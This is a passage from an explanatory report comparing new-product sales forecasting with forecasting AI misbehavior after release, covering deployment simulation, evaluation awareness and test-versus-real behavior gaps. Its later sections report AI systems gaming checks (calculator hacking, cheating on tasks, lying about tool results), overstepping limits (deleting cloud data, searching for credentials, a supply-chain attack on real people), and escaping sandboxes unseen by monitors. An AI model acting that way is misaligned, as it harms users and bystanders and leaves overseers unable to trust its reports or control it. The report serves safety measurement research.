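
**P(regular user) = P(aware) × P(tries it, if aware) × P(buys again, if tried)**

Suppose 60% of 50 million households hear of a new cereal, 20% of those try it, and 40% of those who try it buy it again. The cereal gains 2.4 million regular users. If the company cuts its advertising and only 30% hear of it, the cereal gains only 1.2 million, even if people like it as much as the test predicted. A survey of purchase intentions mainly helps estimate the share of people who will try the cereal once they have heard of it. Promotion and distribution matter for products other than groceries too. *Forecasting New Product Sales from Likelihood of Purchase Ratings* found that the way a new product was promoted and distributed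 had a significant effect on its sales.

Urban and Katz's *Pre-Test-Market Models* (1983) compared the market shares ASSESSOR predicted with the shares the products reached in test markets. The standard deviation of the differences was 1.99 percentage points. If the errors followed a bell curve centered on zero, about two-thirds of the predictions would be within 2 points of the result. An error of 2 points is small for a product with a 20% share, but a product with a predicted share of 4% could easily end up with 2% or 6%.

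When Urban and Katz adjusted for sampling and for the awareness and distribution that the products actually achieved, the standard deviation fell from 1.99 to 1.12 points. The adjustment removed about two-thirds of the squared error, which suggests that ASSESSOR predicted people's reactions to a product better than companies predicted their own success in advertising it and getting it into shops. But when a company has to make a decision, it does not yet know how many people will hear of its product, so 1.99 is the better guide to the accuracy it can expect. Urban and Katz advised companies to use both ASSESSOR and a test market in all but exceptional situations.

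Most of this evidence came from people with an interest in the result. Urban helped develop ASSESSOR, and Katz worked for Management Decision Systems, the firm that applied it for clients. With two colleagues, they reported in *The ASSESSOR Pre-Test Market Evaluation System* (1983) that the firm had used ASSESSOR on 450 new products. According to a study they cited, it reduced failures in test markets by almost half and saved 100 clients an estimated $120 million.

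Other systems of this kind had the same problem. According to Armstrong, Brodie and McIntyre, by 1987 there were more than 1,500 comparisons of forecasts with later results for ASSESSOR, BASES and similar models. The results looked impressive, but the organizations selling the forecasts had made the comparisons themselves. Several reviewers complained about the lack of systematic and unbiased studies. There was also little evidence on whether one system was better than another, or better than the managers' own predictions. NIQ, which now sells BASES, says it is the only sales forecasting model that the Marketing Accountability Standards Board has independently verified. Outside verification is more reassuring than a company checking itself, but the claim comes from NIQ's own advertising.

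### What a correction needs

A correction can only remove errors that repeat. In one study that Armstrong, Brodie and McIntyre cite, salespeople's forecasts had a consistent bias that accounted for up to 60% of the error. A company could subtract that part in advance if it stayed the same, but it could not predict the rest. To tell the two apart, it needs many past forecasts to compare with outcomes. A single survey of 10,000 households gives a precise conversion rate for one year, but doesn't show how much the rate varies from year to year. Ten smaller surveys, each in a different year, would be more useful for measuring that variation.

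The correction also works only if the bias is stable. Sun and Morwitz give the example of a company that plans to cut computer prices by 30% after its survey. Respondents could not have taken the lower price into account, so more of them will buy than the old conversion rate implies, including some who had said no. The forecast will be too low even if the rate was right the year before. A recession would make the forecast too high. A company can adjust for a change it knows about, but it must then estimate how customers will react to the new price, and the earlier surveys may not provide that estimate.

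Finally, the new case has to resemble the old ones. Armstrong and colleagues note that accuracy for a new product depends on how much conversion rates vary between similar products. If past rates for comparable products were 38%, 40% and 42%, a company can use 40% with some confidence. If they were 10%, 40% and 70%, the average is still 40%, but the forecast could be wrong by a large factor. Forecasting is harder for unfamiliar products because people follow through less often on plans to buy them.

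Sun and Morwitz recommend that a company without past data run a small pilot study or use data from a closely related product. If it can do neither, they suggest making reasonable assumptions. To test this, they pretended to have no purchase data and assumed a correlation of 0.53 between intentions and purchases, the average that Sheppard and colleagues found across many kinds of behavior. This version of their model predicted 56 car buyers, close to the actual 51. However, they had also tried correlations of 0.15, 0.76 and 0.92, and they reported the results for 0.53 because it gave the best predictions. They acknowledge that they needed the purchase data to know this. A company launching a new product would have to choose a value without such data.

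### Products that never go on sale

Even a long record of forecasts and outcomes can be misleading, because companies usually drop products with poor forecasts. In *Pre-Test-Market Models*, 63% of the products passed ASSESSOR's screening, and 66% of those succeeded in a test market. These figures do not show how many of the 37% that did not pass would have succeeded. If only 20% of them would have, the screening was good at separating strong products from weak ones, but if 66% would have, choosing the same number of products at random would have worked just as well. The reported fall in test-market failures suggests that the screening did help, but companies that pay for such a test may also be more careful in other ways.

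An AI developer has the same problem if it withholds a model because of alarming test results, since it will never find out how the model would have behaved with the public.

Selection can also make unbiased forecasts look too optimistic. Suppose that two cereals would each win 5% of the market, but by chance the test predicts 7% for one and 3% for the other. The company launches the first and drops the second, so it has sales figures only for the cereal whose forecast was 2 points too high. If this happens repeatedly, the company will conclude that its tests exaggerate by 2 points.

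Subtracting 2 points would then improve the forecasts for other products that had passed the same screening. Making the same subtraction before the company decides what to launch would make the forecasts worse, because the tests are correct on average for the full set of products. This selection effect may explain some of the optimism researchers have found in new-product forecasts. Armstrong, Brodie and McIntyre cite a 1967 survey by Tull in which the median error was 26% and the median forecast was about 22% too high. Tull surveyed products that companies had introduced, and companies are more likely to introduce a product when its forecast is too high than when it is too low.

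Companies can also change a product in response to its test results. ASSESSOR gives managers diagnostic information as well as a forecast, so they might improve a cereal's taste or lower its price before selling it. If sales are then higher than the forecast, the test may still have been accurate for the original cereal. To learn how reliable poor forecasts are, a company would have to sell some of the products that failed the test, unchanged, at least in a small area, and pay for the kind of launch that the test was supposed to prevent.

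## Predicting how often a model will misbehave after release

OpenAI now forecasts how often some of its new models will misbehave in real conversations, and in a few cases it has compared the forecasts with what happened. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI made the most detailed comparison. They replay past conversations through an unreleased model and count how often it misbehaves, a method they call deployment simulation.

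### How deployment simulation works

Suppose that people are using GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT and OpenAI is about to replace it with GPT-5.4. The method has five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with GPT-5.2 and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. GPT-5.4 writes a reply to that message, in a setup that resembles the real product as closely as possible.
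3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has recorded before.
4. The researchers add any important discoveries to their list of known misbehaviors, fix a grading instruction for each one, and count how often each occurs. If the grader finds harassment in 37 of 100,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 37 per 100,000.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same grading instructions to real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare the results with the forecasts.

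Unlike a purchase-intention survey, deployment simulation measures behavior directly, so its result needs no conversion rate if the simulation is realistic enough. In the formula for expected harm, the old conversations supply the usage distribution, *f(s)*, and the new replies supply the misbehavior rate, *m(s)*. The method does not estimate the resulting harm, *h(s)*.

Each simulation ends after one reply, although a real user might respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

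The researchers tested the method on the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the others. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded ChatGPT's business version, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those.

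The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concern disallowed content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely telling a user that work is continuing in the background.

GPT-5 Thinking graded both the pre-release and post-release replies. Using the same grader makes the two rates comparable, but the "observed" rate is only the rate at which the grader flagged replies. If the grader misses half of all harassment in both samples, the forecast will still look accurate.

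### Two competing forecasts

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two other forecasts. One is the naive baseline also used in sales forecasting, which here assumes that GPT-5.4 will misbehave at the same rate as GPT-5.2 did.

The other is a conversion rate in the marketing sense. It starts from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, the stress tests mentioned earlier. For each category, the researchers compared how often three older models failed on these prompts with how often the same models misbehaved in real use. They then fitted a line:

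**log q = α × log x + β**

Here *x* is the share of hard prompts on which a model misbehaves, *q* is the rate at which it misbehaves in real conversations, and *α* and *β* are the values that best fit the older models. If *α* is 1, *q* is always the same multiple of *x*, which is an ordinary conversion rate. For other values of *α*, the multiple changes with *x*.

Three models are very few for fitting a line, and some of the results made little sense. On the hard prompts about sexual content, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 failed 3.9%, 5.4% and 6.6% of the time. Their rates in real conversations ran in the opposite order, at 89, 69 and 53 per 100,000. The fitted line therefore slopes downward, which would mean that models that do worse on the test do better in real use. GPT-5.4 failed 6.7% of the time, so the line's forecast was 54 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 110.

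The line also gave a poor forecast for non-violent wrongdoing, meaning help with crimes such as fraud. GPT-5.4 did not fail on any of the hard prompts, and the line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4. A line fitted to dozens of models might do better, so these poor forecasts do not rule out a useful conversion rate.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest prediction is whether a misbehavior will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues had 13 cases in which both tests gave a prediction and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

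Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model failed on any extremism prompt, so the test showed no change, and the researchers counted this as wrong each time. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, neither method did much better than a coin toss (8 and 9 correct out of 14).

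The researchers usually express the error in a forecast rate as a factor. Forecasting 10 when the actual rate is 20, or 20 when it is 10, is an error of 2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5, but the largest errors were roughly ten times that.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs (20 categories for each of three releases). But some misbehaviors are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

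The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies. The Challenging Prompts do not cover the last three categories.

| Misbehavior | Simulation | Converted from Challenging Prompts | GPT-5.2's rate repeated | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
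| Hate | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | – | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | – | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | – | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted rates better than the Challenging Prompts did in 6 of 9 categories. It did better than the naive baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and a statistical test showed no evidence of an advantage (p = 0.66).

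That score depends on how unlikely the observed count was under each forecast, so a few common misbehaviors largely determine it. The simulation's large advantage on lying about tools almost exactly offset its large disadvantage on fabricated facts. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the baseline, a forecast of no change, in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most for a decision about release, but the baseline is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in those 11 categories. Before release, a developer knows only which changes the simulation predicts, not which will occur. The simulation predicted a change from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and it beat the baseline in only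 four of them.

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered, meaning that the researchers filed them publicly before seeing the outcomes. However, the table shows later forecasts, not the ones they filed in March 2026, before the model's release. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either the naive baseline (p = 0.64) or the Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13).

After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts clearly beat the Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006), but the team then found two mistakes that had favored the simulation. One was an error in the code behind the Challenging Prompts forecasts. The other was a typo that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting both raised the p-value to 0.047. Williams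 and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they say this result should not count as confirmation.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser tool as a calculator but behaved as if it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward during training without doing what its developers intended. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment the company found in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies and concluded that the audit would have caught the problem before release.

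The simulation did much worse at predicting how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. It forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer who trusted the simulation would have expected calculator hacking to fall sharply, but it roughly tripled.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to real conversations between people and GPT-5.4. The model and conversations matched real use, so any difference in the misbehavior rate, apart from chance, had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared this simulation with the original, which had used conversations with GPT-5.2, to measure how changes in what people asked affected the misbehavior rate.

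The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they used different software from the system that serves real users, a problem they say they have since fixed. OpenAI considers it good news that these errors came from the environment, because a company can improve its own simulation more easily than it can predict what users will do. In the grocery forecasts, by contrast, much of the error came from companies misjudging how many people would hear of the product.

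Changes in usage may matter more for other releases. GPT-5.4 replaced a similar model in the same product, and the researchers measured its behavior only in the second and third weeks after release. They warn that their results do not show how well the method would work if a model's abilities suddenly expanded. For example, past conversations with a chatbot that cannot make purchases contain few requests to buy things.

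Misbehavior rates vary from week to week even without a new model. For the typical category, they varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models. OpenAI changed its instructions to the models during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, although they used a longer period.

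### The same question in a real user's account

In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), researchers at Stanford and Cornell Tech, found independent evidence that the environment matters. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Google Gemini users, who logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also gave the same prompts to the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no account or earlier conversation attached. Developers usually run benchmarks this way, which the researchers call offline evaluation.

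Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies. When the researchers asked for five companies offline, Tesla appeared in 93% of the answers and Patagonia in 91%. In people's own accounts, Tesla appeared in 35% and Patagonia in 37%. For all nine prompts, answers varied more in people's accounts than offline. An offline test would have greatly exaggerated how often ChatGPT and Gemini recommend these companies.

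The other four prompts came from benchmarks of knowledge and ethics. On one medical question, users received all four possible answers. But the researchers chose these questions because the models' answers to them already varied offline, so these four prompts cannot show how often a user's account changes an answer.

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to personalization, such as ChatGPT's stored memories of a user, but their comparison cannot separate this from other differences between the consumer products and the bare models, such as hidden instructions that the company adds. In either case, a test of the bare model misses something that affects the product's answers. Participants asked only the questions the researchers gave them, so the study covers how models answer but not what people choose to ask.

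The researchers tried to reproduce this variety with simulated users. Adding someone else's past conversations before a question made the answers vary less than in real accounts, while adding a written profile of an imaginary user tended to make them vary more. The researchers recommend using data from real accounts to calibrate simulated users.

They also gave 514 benchmark questions to ten simulated users of each kind. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one simulated user with a conversation history an answer that it never gave in ten offline attempts. Gemini scored lower overall with every simulated user than in any offline run. The scores differed by a few percentage points, but only 3.7 points separated the first and fifth models on a leaderboard for the same questions, so a ranking based on offline scores might change for real users.

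### Simulating an agent's tools

The environment is harder to reproduce when a model works as an agent. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests to other computers hundreds of times in one session. The files will have changed since the original session, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the agent's tools, generating a plausible result whenever the agent issued a command. They gave the simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. A judge model then compared real and simulated sessions to identify the real one. Without these aids, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did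 so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Simulated sessions that look realistic to a judge model may still produce the wrong misbehavior rate. As a more direct check, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on coding sessions from OpenAI's staff and compared its simulated behavior with its actual behavior in such sessions. The rates were similar, and OpenAI says the differences were "just about" within the margin of error.

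Companies can also use simulation to find faults without forecasting how often they will occur. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents on simulated customers before real customers use them. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes. These tests caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software to interpret such calls, which are faults worth fixing however often they would have occurred. Nubank does not expect the simulation to reproduce real use perfectly, and still bases release decisions on results with real customers.

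### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

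Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, which the grader uses to judge whether the model is being dishonest. Without the reasoning, the average error in predicting misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the WildChat test to five OpenAI models. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is precise enough to distinguish a very common misbehavior from a very rare one, but not to detect a doubling in the rate.

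The forecasts were worst for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure probably exaggerates the usual difference, because it is based on raw ratios, which become very large when one of the rates is close to zero. The average error for all eight misalignment categories, including these six, was a factor of 3.6. Still, WildChat would be a poor guide to agents, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages and 3% consist of a single greeting.

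Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models, made by four developers, to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehavior. Their order was almost the same in both rankings.

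The agreement could mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about serious risks, or that ordinary faults, such as inventing facts, largely determine a model's Petri score as well. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may be biased toward OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model, o3, barely changed the ranking, but o3 could have the same bias. They had no private data from the other companies to check the results against.

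### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has published simulation forecasts in several of its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, starting with the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The company estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues later observed 63. If the card and the study graded harassment the same way, the published forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.4. It was still closer than the revised forecast of 36.5, so making the simulation more realistic did not improve every estimate.

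OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies and called the method "still experimental". Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how accurate that forecast was. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published less than three months later, said that OpenAI's simulation software had changed too much for a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's real rates. OpenAI promised to prioritize such checks in future cards.

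OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, compared with the earlier figure of 56. Most of the drop probably comes from the change in measurement, because OpenAI found no statistically significant change in harassment when it simulated both models with the new software. A company that reworded its purchase-intention question every few months would have the same difficulty establishing a conversion rate between stated intentions and actual purchases.

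Comparing two simulations also removes any bias that affects both models equally. Marketers do something similar when they subtract the previous gap between intentions and purchases from a new forecast. In the GPT-5.4 study, for example, the simulated harassment rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000, and the real rate was 56.0. Raising GPT-5.4's simulated rate of 36.5 by the same proportion gives 54, much closer to the observed 63.4. But across all nine disallowed-content categories, this correction would have worsened about as many forecasts as it improved, which suggests that the bias is not very stable.

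For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a roughly 40% fall in disallowed mental-health replies. It used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p below 0.1) and did not adjust for testing many categories at once. With ten categories, that threshold could produce about one false alarm on average even if nothing had changed.

OpenAI also tested the simulated environment by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. This check cannot detect errors caused by changes in what users ask, so a forecast for a new model could be less accurate.

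In simulated coding sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use by its staff. This agreement is encouraging, but some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast already drew on how people were using the new model.

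The forecast for the next model, by contrast, was a decrease in serious misbehavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 simulated coding tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

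The fall may not be due only to better behavior. OpenAI's monitor relies partly on a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found in separate tests that Astra's reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehavior. Astra also showed more signs than GPT-5.6 Sol of recognizing that it was being tested. Comparing the simulation with real coding sessions would not reveal any misbehavior that the monitor missed in both.

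Williams and colleagues argue in a forum post about their study that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". The cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra contain forecasts, but none compares the previous model's forecasts with its observed rates, category by category. OpenAI could produce such a scorecard by keeping the old simulation software and graders each time it changes them, and running the old graders on real conversations after the release.

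## When being tested changes behavior

Asking people what they plan to buy can change what they buy. *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?* (Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein, 1993) used data on more than 40,000 households, some of which had answered a question about their plans to buy a car or a personal computer. Answering the question a single time raised the share of households that bought a car within six months by more than a third, and raised computer purchases by less. Marketers call this the mere-measurement effect.

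However, households with little intention of buying became less likely to buy when they were asked repeatedly. One plausible explanation is that the question makes people think about the purchase and settle on the opinion they already lean toward. Both effects were weaker among people who had experience with the product.

Wood, Conner and colleagues (2016) pooled 116 tests of such questions in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*. On average, the questions only slightly increased the behavior they asked about, with more effect on easy behaviors than hard ones. A one-third increase in car purchases is therefore unusually large.

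### Self-generated validity

Asking people what they intend to do can also make their behavior match their answers more closely. People who say they will buy a car become more likely to buy one, and people who say they won't become less likely to. Psychologists call this self-generated validity, because asking the question produces some of the accuracy that researchers later find in the answers.

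The effect of a survey on buying behavior is hard to measure, because nobody knows the intentions of people who were never asked. Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005) addressed this in *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?*, using field studies of groceries, cars and computers. They worked out how surveyed consumers' answers related to other information about them, and used that relationship to estimate what both surveyed and unsurveyed consumers intended before the survey. They then checked how closely the estimates matched later purchases in each group. The estimates are rough for both groups, so the comparison is fair as long as the groups are otherwise similar.

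On average, the correlation between intentions and purchases was 58% greater among surveyed consumers. A correlation can be that much greater with almost no difference in total purchases. Suppose 10% of households intend to buy a computer. In the survey sample, 50% of those who intend to buy one do so, as do 5% of everyone else. Among households outside the survey, the rates are 35% and 6.5%. With these made-up rates, the correlation is about 57% higher in the survey sample, but the share of households that buy a computer is almost the same, at 9.5% and 9.35%.

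A company that used the survey's conversion rates would forecast total sales quite well but do much worse at predicting who will buy. If it found 10,000 unsurveyed households that intended to buy and sent them brochures, it would expect 5,000 buyers and get 3,500, unless the brochures changed some minds.

The mere-measurement effect can also distort estimates of total purchases. If asking people about their intentions raises purchases by a third, a 12% purchase rate in the survey sample corresponds to only 9% in the market.

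The company would probably not notice either error if it checked its correction on a second survey. The new respondents would also have answered the question, so their purchases would fit the old conversion rates. A correction fitted and checked only on survey respondents therefore looks more accurate than it is. The company could catch the errors by comparing its forecast with purchases by people outside the survey, as Armstrong and colleagues did for wireless service.

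### Recognizing a test and saying so

AI developers have a related problem. A model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Recognizing a test is different from saying so, and a model can do both without changing its behavior.

Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 recognizes tests by giving it complete records of its own test runs and real conversations and asking whether each was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts against its developers' or users' wishes. Finally, they measured metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model's work.

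| Measure | Traditional tests | Production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the record a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector correctly flagged nearly every test of alignment or capabilities, whether or not the questions were public. It also flagged some real conversations as tests. Some of these mistakes are understandable because many of the users were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

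Simulated deployment, which replays past conversations, came much closer to production traffic, with all three rates within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations with users. An unreleased model has to continue conversations that a different model began, which might be easier to spot.

A detector's success shows only that a model can identify a test when asked. In the alignment tests, GPT-5.2 usually did not mention unprompted that it might be in a test. Newer models seem to raise the possibility more often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test. This figure is not comparable with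 the detector's 98.9–100%, because a model can consider whether it is being evaluated without concluding that it is.

Other models have shown similar changes. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 said significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

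Newer models do not always say more often that they are being tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated it was in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The newer model may have recognized fewer tests, or recognized just as many and said so less often. Anthropic noted that Claude Mythos 5 did not always verbalize its awareness of being tested, so counting such statements can miss much of that awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

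### Acting differently in a test

The best way to test whether awareness matters is to change what a model believes about its situation while keeping the task the same. The blogger peralice did this with Claude Fable 5.2, using a task built to tempt the model into cheating (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The model cheated in 7% of runs when the prompt began by announcing a benchmark of agents' behavior, and in 34% without the announcement. The same announcement barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 53% of runs with it and 57% without it. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

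OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted its performance in opposite directions.

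The two findings may be compatible. The announcement in peralice's experiment included the fact that the benchmark measured behavior, which reveals much of its purpose. A model that detects only that it is in a test has less information about what counts as passing. It might, for example, act as if the test rewarded finishing the job above all else, and ignore a warning that it would have followed in real use.

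Hsu and Arnesen found signs of such mistakes. All six models they studied did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often described the test's purpose incorrectly. The scores therefore made these agents look less safe than they were, although people often assume that a model behaves better when it suspects a test.

Awareness of being tested can distort tests of capabilities too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, while looking for information online, sometimes recognized that its question came from a benchmark and obtained the benchmark's answers. A correct answer found this way is weak evidence of how well the model would search when nobody has written down the answer.

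These doubts make some of the safety results for Mythos 5.2 harder to interpret. AISI told a pre-release version, with its safeguards switched off, to try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach and do. The model refused in 64% of runs, according to 凤凰网. When it did try in the most weakly protected sandbox, it escaped without alerting a monitor 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The escapes show what the model can do, but if it refused partly because it suspected a test, it might refuse less often in real use.

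Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal states for links between awareness of being tested and behavior. An investigator with tools for reading those states reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each one. The judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. These figures come from the model's system card, as quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In that post, cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behavior, or even whether the change was for better or worse. The objection is fair because a developer needs both the direction and the size of the effect to adjust a forecast.

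Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and in 10% of all others. If it classifies 99% of traditional tests as tests, it will misbehave in about 1.1% of them. If it classifies 5.38% of real conversations as tests, it will misbehave in about 9.5% of them. If it classifies 14% of the conversations in a simulated deployment as tests (2.6 × 5.38%), it will misbehave in about 8.7% of them, which is close to the real rate.

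The misbehavior rates in this example are invented. The recognition rates come from a detector answering a direct question, so a model working on a task might recognize fewer tests. Still, the example shows why realistic tests are useful even if the model sometimes recognizes them.

The developer could keep the traditional test and multiply its result by about nine, but that correction would fail if the next model reacted to tests differently. In peralice's experiment, the rate of cheating without the announcement was about 1.1 times the rate with it for Fable 5.1, and about five times for Fable 5.2. A correction based on Fable 5.1 would have been far too small for Fable 5.2.

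### Where the comparison with surveys fails

Answering a survey changes what a household does afterward, so the survey predicts the behavior of the people who took it better than that of everyone else. Testing a model normally leaves it unchanged, so the released version responds to users as it would have without the test. But the model may behave differently during the test itself, and its score is then a poor guide to every conversation after release.

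A company that checks its forecast against its own respondents can't detect self-generated validity. An AI developer that compares test scores with production traffic can see a gap, if its graders can recognize the misbehavior. But a marketer can measure a survey's effect by leaving some households out of it, while an AI developer has no production traffic from a new model before release, so the nearest substitute is simulated deployment.

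What a model does during a test can still affect people outside it. In July 2026, AISI was evaluating Mythos 5's cybersecurity skills when the model attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. Such an attack tampers with something the victims rely on, such as a software package. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In them, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and justified this with invalid arguments.

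Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so its attacks can't all be excused on the grounds that it thought nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behavior by a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because the suspicion may be why it behaved well.

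### Improving the score and improving the outcome

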